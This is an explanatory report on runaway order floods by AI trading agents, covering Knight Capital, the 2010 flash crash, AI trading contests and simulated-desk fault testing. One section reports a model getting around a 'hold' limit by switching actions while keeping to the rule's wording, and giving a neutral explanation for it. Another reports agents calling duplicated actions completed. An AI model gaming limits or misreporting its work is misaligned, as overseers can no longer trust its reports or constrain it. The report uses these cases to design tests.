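# Order floods by autonomous trading agents: simulated tests, controls and detection

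## How a trading agent's decision becomes an order, and what an order flood is

A trading agent is software in which an AI model decides what to buy or sell and can send orders without a person approving each one. An order flood is a burst of far more orders than the agent's task requires or its owner intended. Order floods predate AI agents. Conventional trading programs have caused them through ordinary software faults, most famously at the US broker Knight Capital in 2012. An agent instructed to maximise profit can run into the same sort of fault. Its owner can safely test how bad the result could get on a simulated desk, a test environment in which the agent receives prices and places orders that never reach a real market.

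Many of the newer agents run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. Robinhood, a US retail broker, opened accounts to its customers' AI agents in May 2026 (Robinhood, 2026). By September it reported more than 150,000 of these accounts, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). A person may or may not have to approve such an agent's trades. Robinhood warns customers in its *Agentic Trading overview* that an agent allowed to act without asking can trade without their confirmation. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) scored 26 options-trading systems and found that 17 can execute trades with no mandatory human step.

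### From a decision to a fill

Before a model can decide to sell 100 shares, the agent's code has to describe the market and the account to it. In the simulator that Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) built for *TradeGauntlet*, the model receives the current buy and sell orders, its own open orders and its completed trades every 60 seconds. It replies with orders in JSON, a structured text format that a program can read, and the simulator treats an unreadable reply as a decision to do nothing. A live agent can fetch the same information through tool calls, which are requests to outside software. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* describes tools that let an agent look up its positions, simulate an order and get warnings about it, place the order, cancel it, and check the status of earlier orders. The agent makes these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for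 connecting AI agents to other applications.

The model outputs text. Conventional code turns that text into an order with a stock, a side (buy or sell), a quantity and a type, and sends it to the broker. In some research systems, the model does more of this work. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one in which the model requests any details missing from a vague instruction before converting it into a standard order. According to the survey, most evidence on this step comes from historical replay and dry runs, with little live testing.

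Alpaca is a broker that accepts orders from customers' programs. Its documentation, *Placing Orders*, describes how each order carries a unique ID and how the broker checks that the account can afford the order before accepting it. The broker then chooses where to send the order. *Trade Execution* (2013), an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lists the options: an exchange, a market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy or sell at publicly quoted prices), an electronic network that matches orders, or the broker's own inventory. These steps take time, so the price may have moved before the order arrives.

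When a buyer takes the shares, the order's status changes from "new" to "filled", or to "partially filled" if the buyer wanted only some of them. Alpaca's *Websocket Streaming* describes a connection, separate from the one that carried the order, that sends updates on each order. Alpaca recommends that customers' programs use this stream to track their orders. The agent's code reads the update and subtracts the 100 shares sold from its record of the position. If the account held 1,000 shares, the model's next decision starts from 900.

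Orders to the broker and messages back to the agent travel separately, so orders can still get through when the messages back fail. The broker's record of the position is then correct, but the agent's is wrong, and the agent can keep trading on it.

### The order book and price impact

An order book is the list of waiting buy and sell orders for an asset, ranked by price, then by time of arrival. Here is a small invented example for a stock that trades at about $100.

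| Shares that buyers want | Price | Shares that sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| | $100.04 | 500 |
| | $100.03 | 600 |
| | $100.02 | 400 |
| 300 | $100.00 | |
| 500 | $99.99 | |
| 700 | $99.98 | |

A market order trades immediately at the best prices available in the order book. Suppose buyers are bidding for 300 shares at $100.00, 500 at $99.99 and more than 200 at $99.98. A market order to sell 1,000 shares fills the first two bids and sells the remaining 200 shares at $99.98. The seller receives $99,991, which is $9 less than if all 1,000 shares had sold at the best bid of $100.00. Traders call this shortfall slippage. A limit order sets the worst price its owner will accept. If 400 shares are already on offer at $100.02, a new order to sell 100 shares at $100.02 or higher waits behind them and may take a long time to fill, or never fill.

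While a limit order waits, its owner can cancel it. If 60 of an order's 100 shares have already sold, cancelling withdraws only the other 40. Market orders usually fill too fast to cancel. A control that cancels waiting orders therefore cannot reverse sales an agent has already made.

Price impact is how far a given quantity of buying or selling moves the price. In the example, the sale of 1,000 shares lowered the highest price buyers were offering by two cents, at least until new buyers arrived. Nandi and colleagues note that over short periods, price changes are roughly proportional to the imbalance between buying and selling. If net selling of 10,000 shares lowers a price by five cents, then by the same proportion, net selling of 300,000 shares would lower it by $1.50. That estimate is unreliable because the rule describes ordinary trading, and a long flood may exhaust the supply of buyers.

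Waiting orders can matter even before anyone trades against them. Nandi and colleagues measure imbalance as buy quantity minus sell quantity, divided by their total. The book above has 1,500 shares on each side, so its imbalance is zero. An extra sell order for 3,000 shares at $100.04 takes it to −0.5. In Nasdaq data for one day in June 2012, an imbalance of that size was associated with a fall in Microsoft's price over the next second of about a quarter of the half-spread (half the gap between the best buying and selling prices). For Apple, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. A correlation from one day is weak evidence of cause, but the difference between the two stocks suggests that the relationship depends on the stock.

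### The running case

The following case is invented, with round numbers that make the later tests and controls easier to compare.

An owner tells an agent to maximise profit. The agent holds 1,000 shares of a $100 stock, and its model decides to sell them all in orders of 100, a sensible way to avoid using up the buy orders in the book all at once. The order code keeps selling 100 shares at a time while the recorded position is above zero. A bug stops the code from recording fills, so the recorded position stays at 1,000 and the code keeps sending five orders a second.

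Two seconds later, ten orders have gone out and the job is complete, but the code keeps sending orders. After ten minutes it has sent 3,000 orders for a total of 300,000 shares, worth about $30 million at the starting price. If they all fill, the account has sold 299,000 shares that it never owned.

In a short sale, the seller borrows shares, sells them, and must later buy the same number to return. Not every account permits this. Robinhood at first restricted agents to "long" stock orders, which rules out short sales, so the flood should end when the original shares run out. Alpaca permits short sales but counts the value of each one against the account's buying power. For a market order, it values the shares at 3% above the current asking price. At a steady $100 a share, the 2,990 orders after the tenth would need about $30.8 million, and an account with $1 million of buying power would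 start having orders rejected after roughly 21 seconds. The full flood in the running example therefore requires a large account, such as a trading firm's, or one where this check is missing or too loose.

The flood is also slow by the standards of automated trading. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced a rule on checks before orders reach a market, gives the example of a fault that sends 1,000 orders a second. If each order were for 300 shares at $20 each, the fault would produce 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two unnoticed minutes.

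### Three routes to a flood

The running case is an example of looping order code. One decision leads to endless orders because the code never registers that it has finished. A milder problem is the automatic retry, in which a program resends a request after the reply is lost. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested this with agents doing general computer tasks. Leading models told to act exactly once repeated an action whose confirmation was missing in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked first. Automatic retries in the surrounding software cut the rate at which actions happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. A duplicated action is much smaller than a flood of 3,000 orders, but the result suggests that the code around the model is one place to look for the fault.

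Idempotency keys, the standard remedy for duplicate requests, work poorly in the running case. An idempotency key is a label on a request, and a system that supports such keys acts at most once on requests with the same label. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. Each pass of the loop creates a new order, so if the content includes a fresh order ID, all 3,000 keys differ and all 3,000 orders go through. Without the ID, identical orders in the same block of time would share a key, and only one would go through. That would slow the flood but also block legitimate orders, since the agent was supposed to send ten identical ones.

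A flood can also come from a strategy that itself places very many orders, even when the code works and the position record is correct. For example, an agent might discover that it earns a little by offering to buy and sell in 200 stocks at once, and replace both offers in every stock five times a second. That is 2,000 new orders a second, all of them part of its plan. The owner asked for profit and didn't think to limit the number of orders. A market-making firm might do the same thing on purpose, so whether this counts as a flood depends on what the owner intended, which makes it harder to recognise than a loop.

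Finally, many agents can each send one order at nearly the same time. If 300 agents each sell 1,000 shares, they put 300,000 shares on the market, the same number as in the running case, with no bug and no unusual activity in any account. They only need a common trigger. Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which the trigger was a fake headline. Each agent sold its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

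An order flood does not require a fast model. Language models are slow by market standards, and Wang and Saxena timed one published agent design at over four minutes per decision. If the code had to consult that model before every order, the agent could send only two orders in ten minutes. But in the running case, the model decides once to sell the position, and the code then sends order after order without a new decision. At five orders a second, it sends 1,200 orders in the four minutes before the model can decide again. Even then the model may not intervene, because the recorded position is still 1,000 and the sale appears to have barely begun.

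The model may also have written the repeating code. Robinhood's connection works with coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which write and run programs. A standing instruction can have a similar effect. One of Robinhood's examples is to buy $100 of a stock whenever it falls by 2% or more in a day. If a program carries out that instruction but fails to record that it has already bought that day, it has the same bug as the running case, except that it buys instead of sells.

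### Who bears the harm

In its 2010 rule, the SEC said that a broker's uncontrolled access to markets could endanger the broker's own finances, those of other market participants, the integrity of trading and the stability of the financial system. In an order flood, the corresponding risks are losses to the agent's owner, losses to other traders and disorder in the market as a whole.

The owner's loss depends largely on what the price does afterwards. Suppose the 300,000 shares sell at an average of $95 and the price then returns to $100. The account took in $28.5 million and must pay $29.9 million for the 299,000 shares it owes, a loss of $1.4 million on a job that should have raised about $100,000. If the price stays down, the owner may come out ahead by luck. If it climbs past $100, the loss keeps growing, and the loss on a short sale is unlimited because a share price has no upper limit.

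Other traders can lose money without making a mistake. Many investors leave their broker a stop order, which becomes a market order once the price passes a chosen level. An investor with 200 shares and a stop at $96 might sell at $95.50 during the flood and then have to pay $100 a share to buy them back, losing $900. Whoever bought at $95.50 has gained, so part of this harm is a transfer from one trader to another.

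Market disorder is harder to measure. Buyers who cannot tell a software fault from bad news may withdraw, which leaves fewer orders in the book and makes each further sale move the price more. On 6 May 2010 US markets fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered soon after, a pattern traders call a flash crash. The SEC worried that an error in one security could start a shock that spreads to others in the same way.

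The three harms can occur separately. In a stock that trades 50 million shares a day, the running case adds about a quarter to the normal rate of trading, and the owner could lose a lot of money with little effect on the market. In a stock that trades a million shares a day, the same flood runs at almost twelve times the normal rate. If 300 agents produce the flood by selling 1,000 shares each, a severe fall in the price may cost each owner only a few thousand dollars, so a test that measures one account's losses would miss most of the damage.

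## What real order floods and live trading agents have shown

On 1 August 2012, a fault in Knight Capital's software produced more than 4 million unwanted trades in about 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The fault was nearly the same as the bug in the running case, although Knight's software contained no AI model. The public record on AI agents is newer and limited mainly to trading contests and a few small losses. It shows how differently models can trade under the same instructions.

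### Knight Capital, August 2012

The fullest official account is the SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight sent orders to the market through a program named SMARS. Other parts of Knight's system passed SMARS a "parent" order, such as a customer's order to buy 1,000 shares, and SMARS split it into smaller "child" orders for exchanges and other trading venues. The order code in the running case does the same job. Both programs need a count of the shares already traded to determine when to stop sending orders.

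An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, once kept such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counting step to an earlier point in the SMARS code, which left Power Peg unable to detect when a parent order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change, and nobody noticed the defect for seven years because the function was not in use.

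The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for retail investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to remove Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would start the new code instead. From 27 July its technicians installed the update in stages on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but one technician missed a server. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required it.

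On 1 August, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession and kept sending them after each parent order was complete. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

| | Running case | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Original job | Sell 1,000 shares | 212 parent orders |
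| Duration | 10 minutes | About 45 minutes |
| Stocks | 1 | 154 |
| Volume of activity | 3,000 orders | Over 4 million trades |
| Shares | 300,000 | Over 397 million |
| Average rate in each stock | 5 orders a second | About 10 trades a second |

Knight's flood was similar to the one in the running case, though its total was much larger. Its trades averaged about 100 shares, the same size as the orders in that case, and came only about twice as fast in each stock. The total was so large because the fault ran in 154 stocks at once and lasted more than four times as long.

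Knight ended up with unintended positions in 154 stocks, made up of long positions worth about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions worth about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost roughly 7% of the combined value of these positions.

Knight's trading also affected other traders. In 75 of the stocks, it made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. The SEC noted that some market participants got worse prices as a result and others got better ones.

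#### Missed warnings and a failed repair

Knight had a chance to find the problem before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, one of its systems sent staff 97 automated emails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". A separate group of orders, for pre-market trading, had triggered them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the 9:30 opening or used them afterwards to diagnose the fault.

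Once the flood began, the unwanted shares piled up in an internal account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block new orders. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected positions from several sources. Their monitoring screen showed positions without their limits, raised no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

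Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept making an average of about 89,000 trades a minute. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but further orders that carried the flag then started Power Peg on those servers as well.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million through another mistake. After a weekend exercise with test data, one of its trading desks kept using that data to generate live quotes on Monday morning. Knight made changes specific to that system but did not consider more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders from any source. The loss also shows why anyone who builds a simulated desk must prevent test data from reaching live trading code.

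The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in its first enforcement action under its 2010 market access rule.

#### How far the comparison with the running case goes

In the running case, the agent's only record of its position is wrong. At Knight, one component had a correct record that did not reach another. A tester should therefore test both faults by corrupting the record in one trial and blocking the message that carries it in another. The second trial matters because an agent could correctly report that its job was complete while its order code kept trading.

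The Knight case also shows why testing new code on its own may miss the danger. Seven servers ran the new code without trouble, but the flood came when new orders reached another server that still interpreted the flag in the old way. An AI agent that writes and installs its own order code could create the same mix of versions, for example by updating one running copy of a program but not another. The Knight case doesn't show how often agents would do this, but testers can easily recreate the situation.

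Knight was also a broker with its own market access. In a small retail account, a buying-power check could stop the same fault much sooner.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

A trading program can also contribute to a crash while following its instructions exactly. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, investigated the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Their final findings are dated 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

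Much of the investigation concerned one large sale of E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the seller used a program to sell 75,000 contracts to protect an existing shareholding. The program fed orders into the market at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes.

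If 50,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next, and if volume then doubles to 100,000, it sells 9,000. This rule makes sense when volume is high because many people want to buy, since a large seller can then trade without moving the price much. It works badly when volume rises because traders are rushing to sell. The program then sells faster into a falling market, and it has no instruction to stop at any price.

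High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within very short periods, helped create this sort of misleading volume. They bought many of the contracts, then began to sell them, largely to one another. The staff found that in one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. A program that sold 9% of volume would count those trades like any others and sell about 2,400 more contracts, although the firms had added almost no lasting demand.

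The seller in 2010 intended to sell all 75,000 contracts, so the sale does not meet the definition of an order flood. It is still relevant because of the instruction given to the execution program. An AI agent could make a sensible decision to sell, with a correct position record and a correct total, pass it to a similar program, and still sell at a destructive pace. To catch that, a test has to include a market in which volume rises as buyers disappear, because the program would look safe in a replay of a calm day.

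#### The dispute over the cause

According to WatersTechnology's summary, the staff found that the large seller triggered the crash. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, described the same report differently, saying in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were already struggling to find buyers. The sale of contracts worth over $4 billion then shocked the market, and traders who exploit price differences between markets spread the disruption to other venues within minutes.

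CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, also objected to the emphasis on one seller, whose orders were a small part of the trading. The program's own rule lends this argument some support. At 9% of volume, selling 75,000 contracts requires total trading of about 833,000, most of it by others. But the seller's share of volume doesn't show how much of the fall it caused, because a seller can have an outsized effect on price if it keeps selling while everyone else is trying to avoid holding the contracts.

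Another explanation emerged in 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader based near London, with manipulating the E-mini market. They alleged that he had placed large sell orders he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing, and that these orders contributed to the imbalance before the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not establish how much his orders affected the market that day.

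These explanations can all be partly right. Spoofed sell orders could have discouraged buyers in an already nervous market, which would have made the large sale more damaging. The dispute gives testers a reason to vary the state of the market as well as the agent. If the same sell program does little harm with a full order book and severe harm with a thin one, a single result would misrepresent the risk.

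### How live AI agents have traded

The best-known public test of AI models as traders is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models traded cryptocurrency derivatives on Hyperliquid, an online exchange. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the set-up. Nof1 gave each model $10,000 of real money, the same instructions and data, and the single goal of maximising profit. No person approved the trades.

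Each model received market data and the state of its account every two to three minutes. It could buy, sell, hold or close a position, and conventional code carried out its choice. In one example, a Claude model bought 0.62 bitcoin with borrowed money, a position worth about $67,000 in an account worth about $10,000. It then chose to hold 443 times in a row over almost 16 hours, until bitcoin reached the target price and the position closed automatically.

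This design made a flood like the running case unlikely. A model could not add to a position or sell part of it, so it could not split one sale into many. It also had no record of its previous actions, so if the code had supplied an outdated position, the model could not have checked it against what it had already done. Nof1 did not report a test of that fault, but it would be easy to introduce on a simulated desk.

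During development, Nof1 found that models tended to trade too often, taking quick, tiny gains that fees then wiped out. Trading costs dominated the results. Nof1 then rewrote the instructions to require an exit plan for each trade and to encourage fewer, larger positions. The models had been trying to maximise profit throughout, but that goal alone did not stop them from trading too much.

#### Very different rates under the same instructions

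Protos reported in *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* that Gemini made 238 trades in the contest's first season and Claude made 38. Four of the six models lost money.

Nof1 later had eight models trade US technology stocks in four two-week contests, again with $10,000 each. In the contest where models could see how their rivals were doing, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. Grok's result was the best of all. Only six of the 32 results from the four contests showed a profit, and the models lost about a third of their capital overall.

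A separate experiment found a similar spread. In *Testing AI in the Real World* (HKU Business School, 2026), University of Hong Kong researchers connected ten models to live data on currencies, a share index and precious metals. Each model started with $100,000, which may have been simulated even though the data was live. All ten had the same tools and borrowing limits, and the researchers prescribed no strategy.

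| Contest | Length | Higher trade count | Lower trade count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | About two weeks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 238 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 38 |
| Alpha Arena, later stock contest | Two weeks | Qwen: 1,418 | Grok 4.20: 158 |
| University of Hong Kong | Six weeks | DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: over 1,000 each | Grok-4.1 Fast: about 200 |

A model's family name is a poor guide to how much it will trade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 38 trades in about two weeks of the first Alpha Arena season, while Claude Opus 4.6 made more than 1,000 in six weeks in Hong Kong, at least ten times as many per week. Qwen's trading rate was lower in Hong Kong, where Qwen3.5 Plus made between 500 and 800 trades in the six weeks, compared with Qwen's 1,418 in two weeks at Alpha Arena. The model versions, markets and instructions all differed, so these results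 cannot show which of them caused the changes. An owner who replaces a model or edits its instructions should therefore measure the agent's normal trading rate again.

These rates are all far below the five orders a second in the running case. Qwen made 1,418 trades in two weeks, and the running case's code would send that many orders in less than five minutes.

However, the comparison is incomplete because the contests published trades but not orders. An agent that constantly places and cancels orders might send thousands of them and complete hardly any trades. Testers need a log of every order, including those that never filled, to find that kind of flood.

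#### Misreading the account and getting around a rule

Nof1 also described errors that could matter more than the number of trades. Early versions of its instructions listed market data from newest to oldest. Several models read the list in the opposite direction, despite notes explaining the order, and drew the wrong conclusion about the market. Reversing the list fixed the immediate problem. Another version used "free collateral" and "available cash" to mean the same thing. The models sometimes guessed correctly and sometimes became indecisive, until Nof1 clarified the terms.

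In these failures, the models misread correct data, whereas in the running case the data itself is wrong. Both can produce the same symptom, such as an agent overestimating how much it has to sell, but they need different repairs. A test should therefore save the exact text the model received along with the broker's records.

In one trial, Nof1 allowed Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose "hold" no more than three times in a row. The model's internal reasoning included complaints about the limit. The model then kept to the wording of the rule but avoided its purpose by using a different action, one for setting a trading plan, before going back to holding. It gave a neutral explanation for using that action.

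This was a single example from one model, and it resulted in less trading. But the same approach could defeat a badly written limit on orders. For example, if a rule caps new orders but ignores changes to existing ones, an agent could change its existing orders any number of times. Testers can check for this in simulation by setting a limit that conflicts with the agent's goal and recording every type of action the agent takes next.

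Nof1 warned that its first season was short and had a small sample, and that the results might depend on the wording of the prompt. The contest is therefore weak evidence of which model trades best. These limits matter less to testers looking for errors to reproduce, because one clear failure is enough to justify a test.

### Errors that cost owners real money

On 22 February 2026, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on X and sent its entire holdings instead, one of the most expensive errors on record for an AI trading agent. The bot said the holdings were worth about $250,000, according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026). An OpenAI employee had built the bot with $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". The error came within three days of its going live.

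The direct loss came out of the bot's holdings, and the stranger gained. Because this was a single transfer rather than a flood, a limit on the number of actions per minute would not have stopped it, but a limit on the value of each payment could have. The bot also had no connection to a brokerage account, so the incident is weak evidence about what would happen with share orders. It does show that instructing a model to avoid mistakes is no substitute for a control outside the model.

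Other losses have been much smaller and more ordinary. Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania, gave his agent about $30 to bet on Kalshi, a market where people trade contracts on future events. It won around 60% of its trades on bitcoin prices but eventually lost the whole stake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*. Nesler had mostly tested the agent in a simulated account at Alpaca. His loss and those at Alpha Arena came from bad bets, with no sign of a software fault. They harmed only Nesler and Nof1, which had put up the money at Alpha Arena.

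Owners will probably bear such losses themselves. Finder reviewed the terms of five platforms that offer AI trading agents to retail customers, including Robinhood, and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The US scheme that protects customers when a brokerage firm fails does not cover trades an agent makes by mistake.

The official findings on Knight and the 2010 crash both concern conventional programs. The losses by AI agents described here came from small accounts or a mistaken transfer, and none disrupted a market. A Bloomberg reporter's story in the Los Angeles Times said that the effect of AI agents on markets "has yet to be established". This is difficult partly because an order may not show whether a person, a conventional program or an AI model decided to send it. An investigator would need the agent's logs to tell a model's error from an ordinary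 software fault, and those logs may exist only on the owner's computer.

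## Testing one agent on a simulated desk

To test the running case, a tester needs an agent with 1,000 shares to sell, order code that fails to record the agent's sales, and a simulated market to receive the orders. The tester can count the 3,000 orders in any simulator, but needs one whose prices react to orders to measure how far they would push down the price.

### Replays, practice accounts and responsive markets

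The simplest simulator replays past prices. It gives the agent a stock's price at 10:00 on some earlier day and fills the agent's orders at or near that price. The agent's selling cannot change the price at 10:01, because that price is already in the file. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed prices for about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index over one October, with no fees or slippage.

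Many brokers also offer a practice account, which fills simulated orders at live prices. The agent can use much the same connection, order format and status messages as it would with real money, which makes the account useful for finding faults in the code that communicates with the broker. But the agent's orders never reach the real market, so they can't affect its prices.

Suppose the price in either simulator stays at $100 throughout the running example. The account sells 300,000 shares for $30 million and owes 299,000 shares worth $29.9 million. That leaves $100,000, the amount the original job should have raised, so the error would not appear in a test that measured only profit. It would appear in the order log, which would list 3,000 orders where ten were enough. Replays and practice accounts can therefore reveal a runaway order count, but not the harm those orders would do to a market.

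In a responsive market, the agent's orders affect the next price. Some simulators calculate this effect with a formula. Others contain many simulated traders, whose trades move the price. Nandi and colleagues used one of these, ABIDES, to check results from their own simulator, TradeGauntlet. They used a standard ABIDES market with 1,116 simulated traders, including 102 value traders, who trade on an estimate of what the asset is worth. They also ran a version with only 20 value traders. A tester could do the same to see how an agent behaves when buyers are scarce.

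A flood test needs a market in which continued selling can keep lowering the price. In TradeGauntlet, Nandi and colleagues can switch the price's reaction to orders on or off. When it is on, an imbalance in the order book shifts the quotes by one or two ticks, the smallest steps in which the price can move. The simulator measures that shift from an underlying price that the agent cannot affect, so the shift would be no larger after ten minutes of steady selling than after a few seconds. This is adequate for their main question, about orders that an agent places and soon cancels, but not for testing a flood.

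### How far the running case moves the price

Wang and Saxena built a market of that kind to test hundreds of agents at once, but its price rule also works for one. The asset is always worth $100. Each second, the price changes according to this formula:

change in price = price impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + random movement

In a calm market the price impact is $0.0004 a share. It can rise to up to five times that level, depending on how volatile the price was over the previous 60 seconds. The random movement is usually about a cent. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate when it is above.

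In the running case, the agent sells 500 shares a second. In the first second, this lowers the price by 500 × $0.0004, or 20 cents. The value traders respond by buying 16 shares in the next second, so net selling drops to 484 shares and the price falls another 19 cents. They buy more as the price falls, so each further fall is smaller. The price settles $6.25 below value (500 ÷ 80), where the value traders buy as fast as the agent sells.

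The table below applies the rule with the price impact held at its calm level and the random movement left out.

| Time | Shares the agent has sold | Value traders' buying, shares a second | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1,000 | 31 | $99.61 |
| 10 seconds | 5,000 | 139 | $98.26 |
| 30 seconds | 15,000 | 312 | $96.11 |
| 50 seconds | 25,000 | 402 | $94.98 |
| 2 minutes | 60,000 | 490 | $93.88 |
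| 10 minutes | 300,000 | 500 | $93.75 |

The intended sale of 1,000 shares lowers the price by 39 cents. Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall to at least 5% below value within the hour, and the running case reaches that threshold after about 50 seconds and 250 orders. Most of the price fall happens in the first two minutes. The remaining eight minutes account for 240,000 of the 300,000 shares sold but lower the price by only another 13 cents.

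A higher price impact makes the price fall faster but does not change where it settles. If price impact were five times its calm level from the start, the price would fall 5% in about ten seconds and still settle at $93.75. The depth of the fall depends on the value traders' demand. With half that demand the price would settle $12.50 below value, and with twice that demand about $3.13 below, too small a fall to count as a flash crash.

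Wang and Saxena's results support this arithmetic. They simulated a program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. Dividing that rate by 80 gives a predicted fall of $2.50, and their average deepest fall was 2.6%. For 220,000 shares over five minutes, the predicted fall is about $9.17, and they measured 9.2%. Halving the value traders' demand roughly doubled the two falls, to 5.1% and 18.4%, but doubling the price impact did not change either fall.

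In the running case, the assumed number of buyers can determine whether a test finds a crash. A tester should run the same fault with several levels of buying and report all the results. The rule also overstates how much selling the market can absorb, because its value traders never run out of money or become too afraid to buy. They would keep buying 500 shares a second from a faulty program for as long as it kept selling.

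In this market the account receives an average of about $94.08 a share, or $28.2 million in all. Buying back the 299,000 shares it owes at $100 each would leave it about $1.7 million in debt. Since it began with shares worth $100,000, its total loss would be about $1.8 million, compared with no loss in the replay at a flat price.

### Planting one fault at a time

A test should begin with a run that has no planted fault. The agent in the running example should send ten orders and stop. If it floods the market in this run, the cause is its strategy or its ordinary code, and planting a fault would only make that cause harder to find.

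The tester then adds one fault and changes nothing else. Yan and colleagues did this in *TradeTrap* so they could attribute any change in an agent's trading to the part they had disturbed. The table below shows what five faults would do to the running case's order code if neither the model nor a limit intervened.

| Fault | How to plant it | Orders sent | Shares sold short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost confirmation | Fill each order but block the message that reports it | 3,000 in ten minutes | 299,000 |
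| Repeated request | Send every order twice but record only one fill | 20 | 1,000 |
| Stale position | Deliver every position update 30 seconds late | 160 | 15,000 |
| Wrong unit | Treat an order for 100 shares as 100 lots of 100 shares | 1 | 9,000 |
| Restart | Stop the program after five orders, then reload the starting position | 15 | 500 |

Only the lost confirmation causes an endless flood. The late updates cause a flood that stops by itself after 32 seconds, which could be long enough for a 4% fall in Wang and Saxena's market. The wrong unit makes the agent sell 10,000 shares in a single order, so a test that counted only orders would miss it. The restart could do more harm than it appears to, because many systems restart a failed program automatically. If the program failed again after every five orders, it would keep reloading a position of 1,000 shares and never finish.

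#### Changing the instruction

The tester should repeat each of these runs with different instructions. A neutral instruction might be to sell 1,000 shares during the next ten minutes. Another might be to maximise profit, and a third might add a limit, such as never selling more than 1,000 shares in total. Testing five faults and a fault-free case with three instructions each gives 18 combinations, or 360 runs if each is repeated 20 times.

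Testing an agent on a simulated desk need not be expensive. Nandi and colleagues paid $18.60 at list prices to run 1,680 sessions of 12 simulated minutes each, using two of Anthropic's Claude models with extended reasoning switched off. A larger model that reasoned at length before each decision would cost more.

#### Repeating the test

A seed is a number that fixes a simulator's random draws. Using the same 20 seeds for every combination tests each instruction in the same 20 markets, so a difference between instructions is less likely to come from luck. Seeds do not fix the model's replies, which can vary even when its input is identical. Nandi and colleagues saved every reply so they could replay any session exactly.

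Testing the model takes more runs than testing the loop. Once the lost confirmation has started the loop, the code sends the same 3,000 orders in every run, and the random movement in Wang and Saxena's market changes the price by only a few cents. But a model might detect the problem in one run and miss it in the next. If it stops the flood in all 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Bringing that figure down to 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure. Those runs should use many different market paths, since repeated runs on one path may all succeed or fail for the same reason.

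Unreadable replies also need care. Nandi and colleagues classed the 118 sessions with such replies as incomplete and left them out of their paired comparisons. In a flood test, those sessions could be the most interesting, because a live program might respond to an unreadable reply by asking again or repeating the last order.

#### What to record

The log needs to include every order, the exact text the model received, the model's replies, the account's true position and the position reported to the agent. A model might write that its position looks wrong while the order code keeps selling, so the tester should note both the time of the first such remark and the time of the last order.

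The model also needs data that could reveal the fault. After one minute of the running case in Wang and Saxena's market, the account has taken in about $2.9 million from selling a holding worth $100,000, yet its recorded position is still 1,000 shares. A model that receives the cash balance can detect the contradiction. If the fault also froze the cash balance, even a careful model might have no sign of the error. A tester should run both versions, since the second shows whether anything outside the model would catch the error.

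### What happened when a position never changed

Yan and colleagues tested a fault very similar to the one in the running case. They intercepted the function an agent used to look up its holdings and made it return the same number every time. A separate file held the true record.

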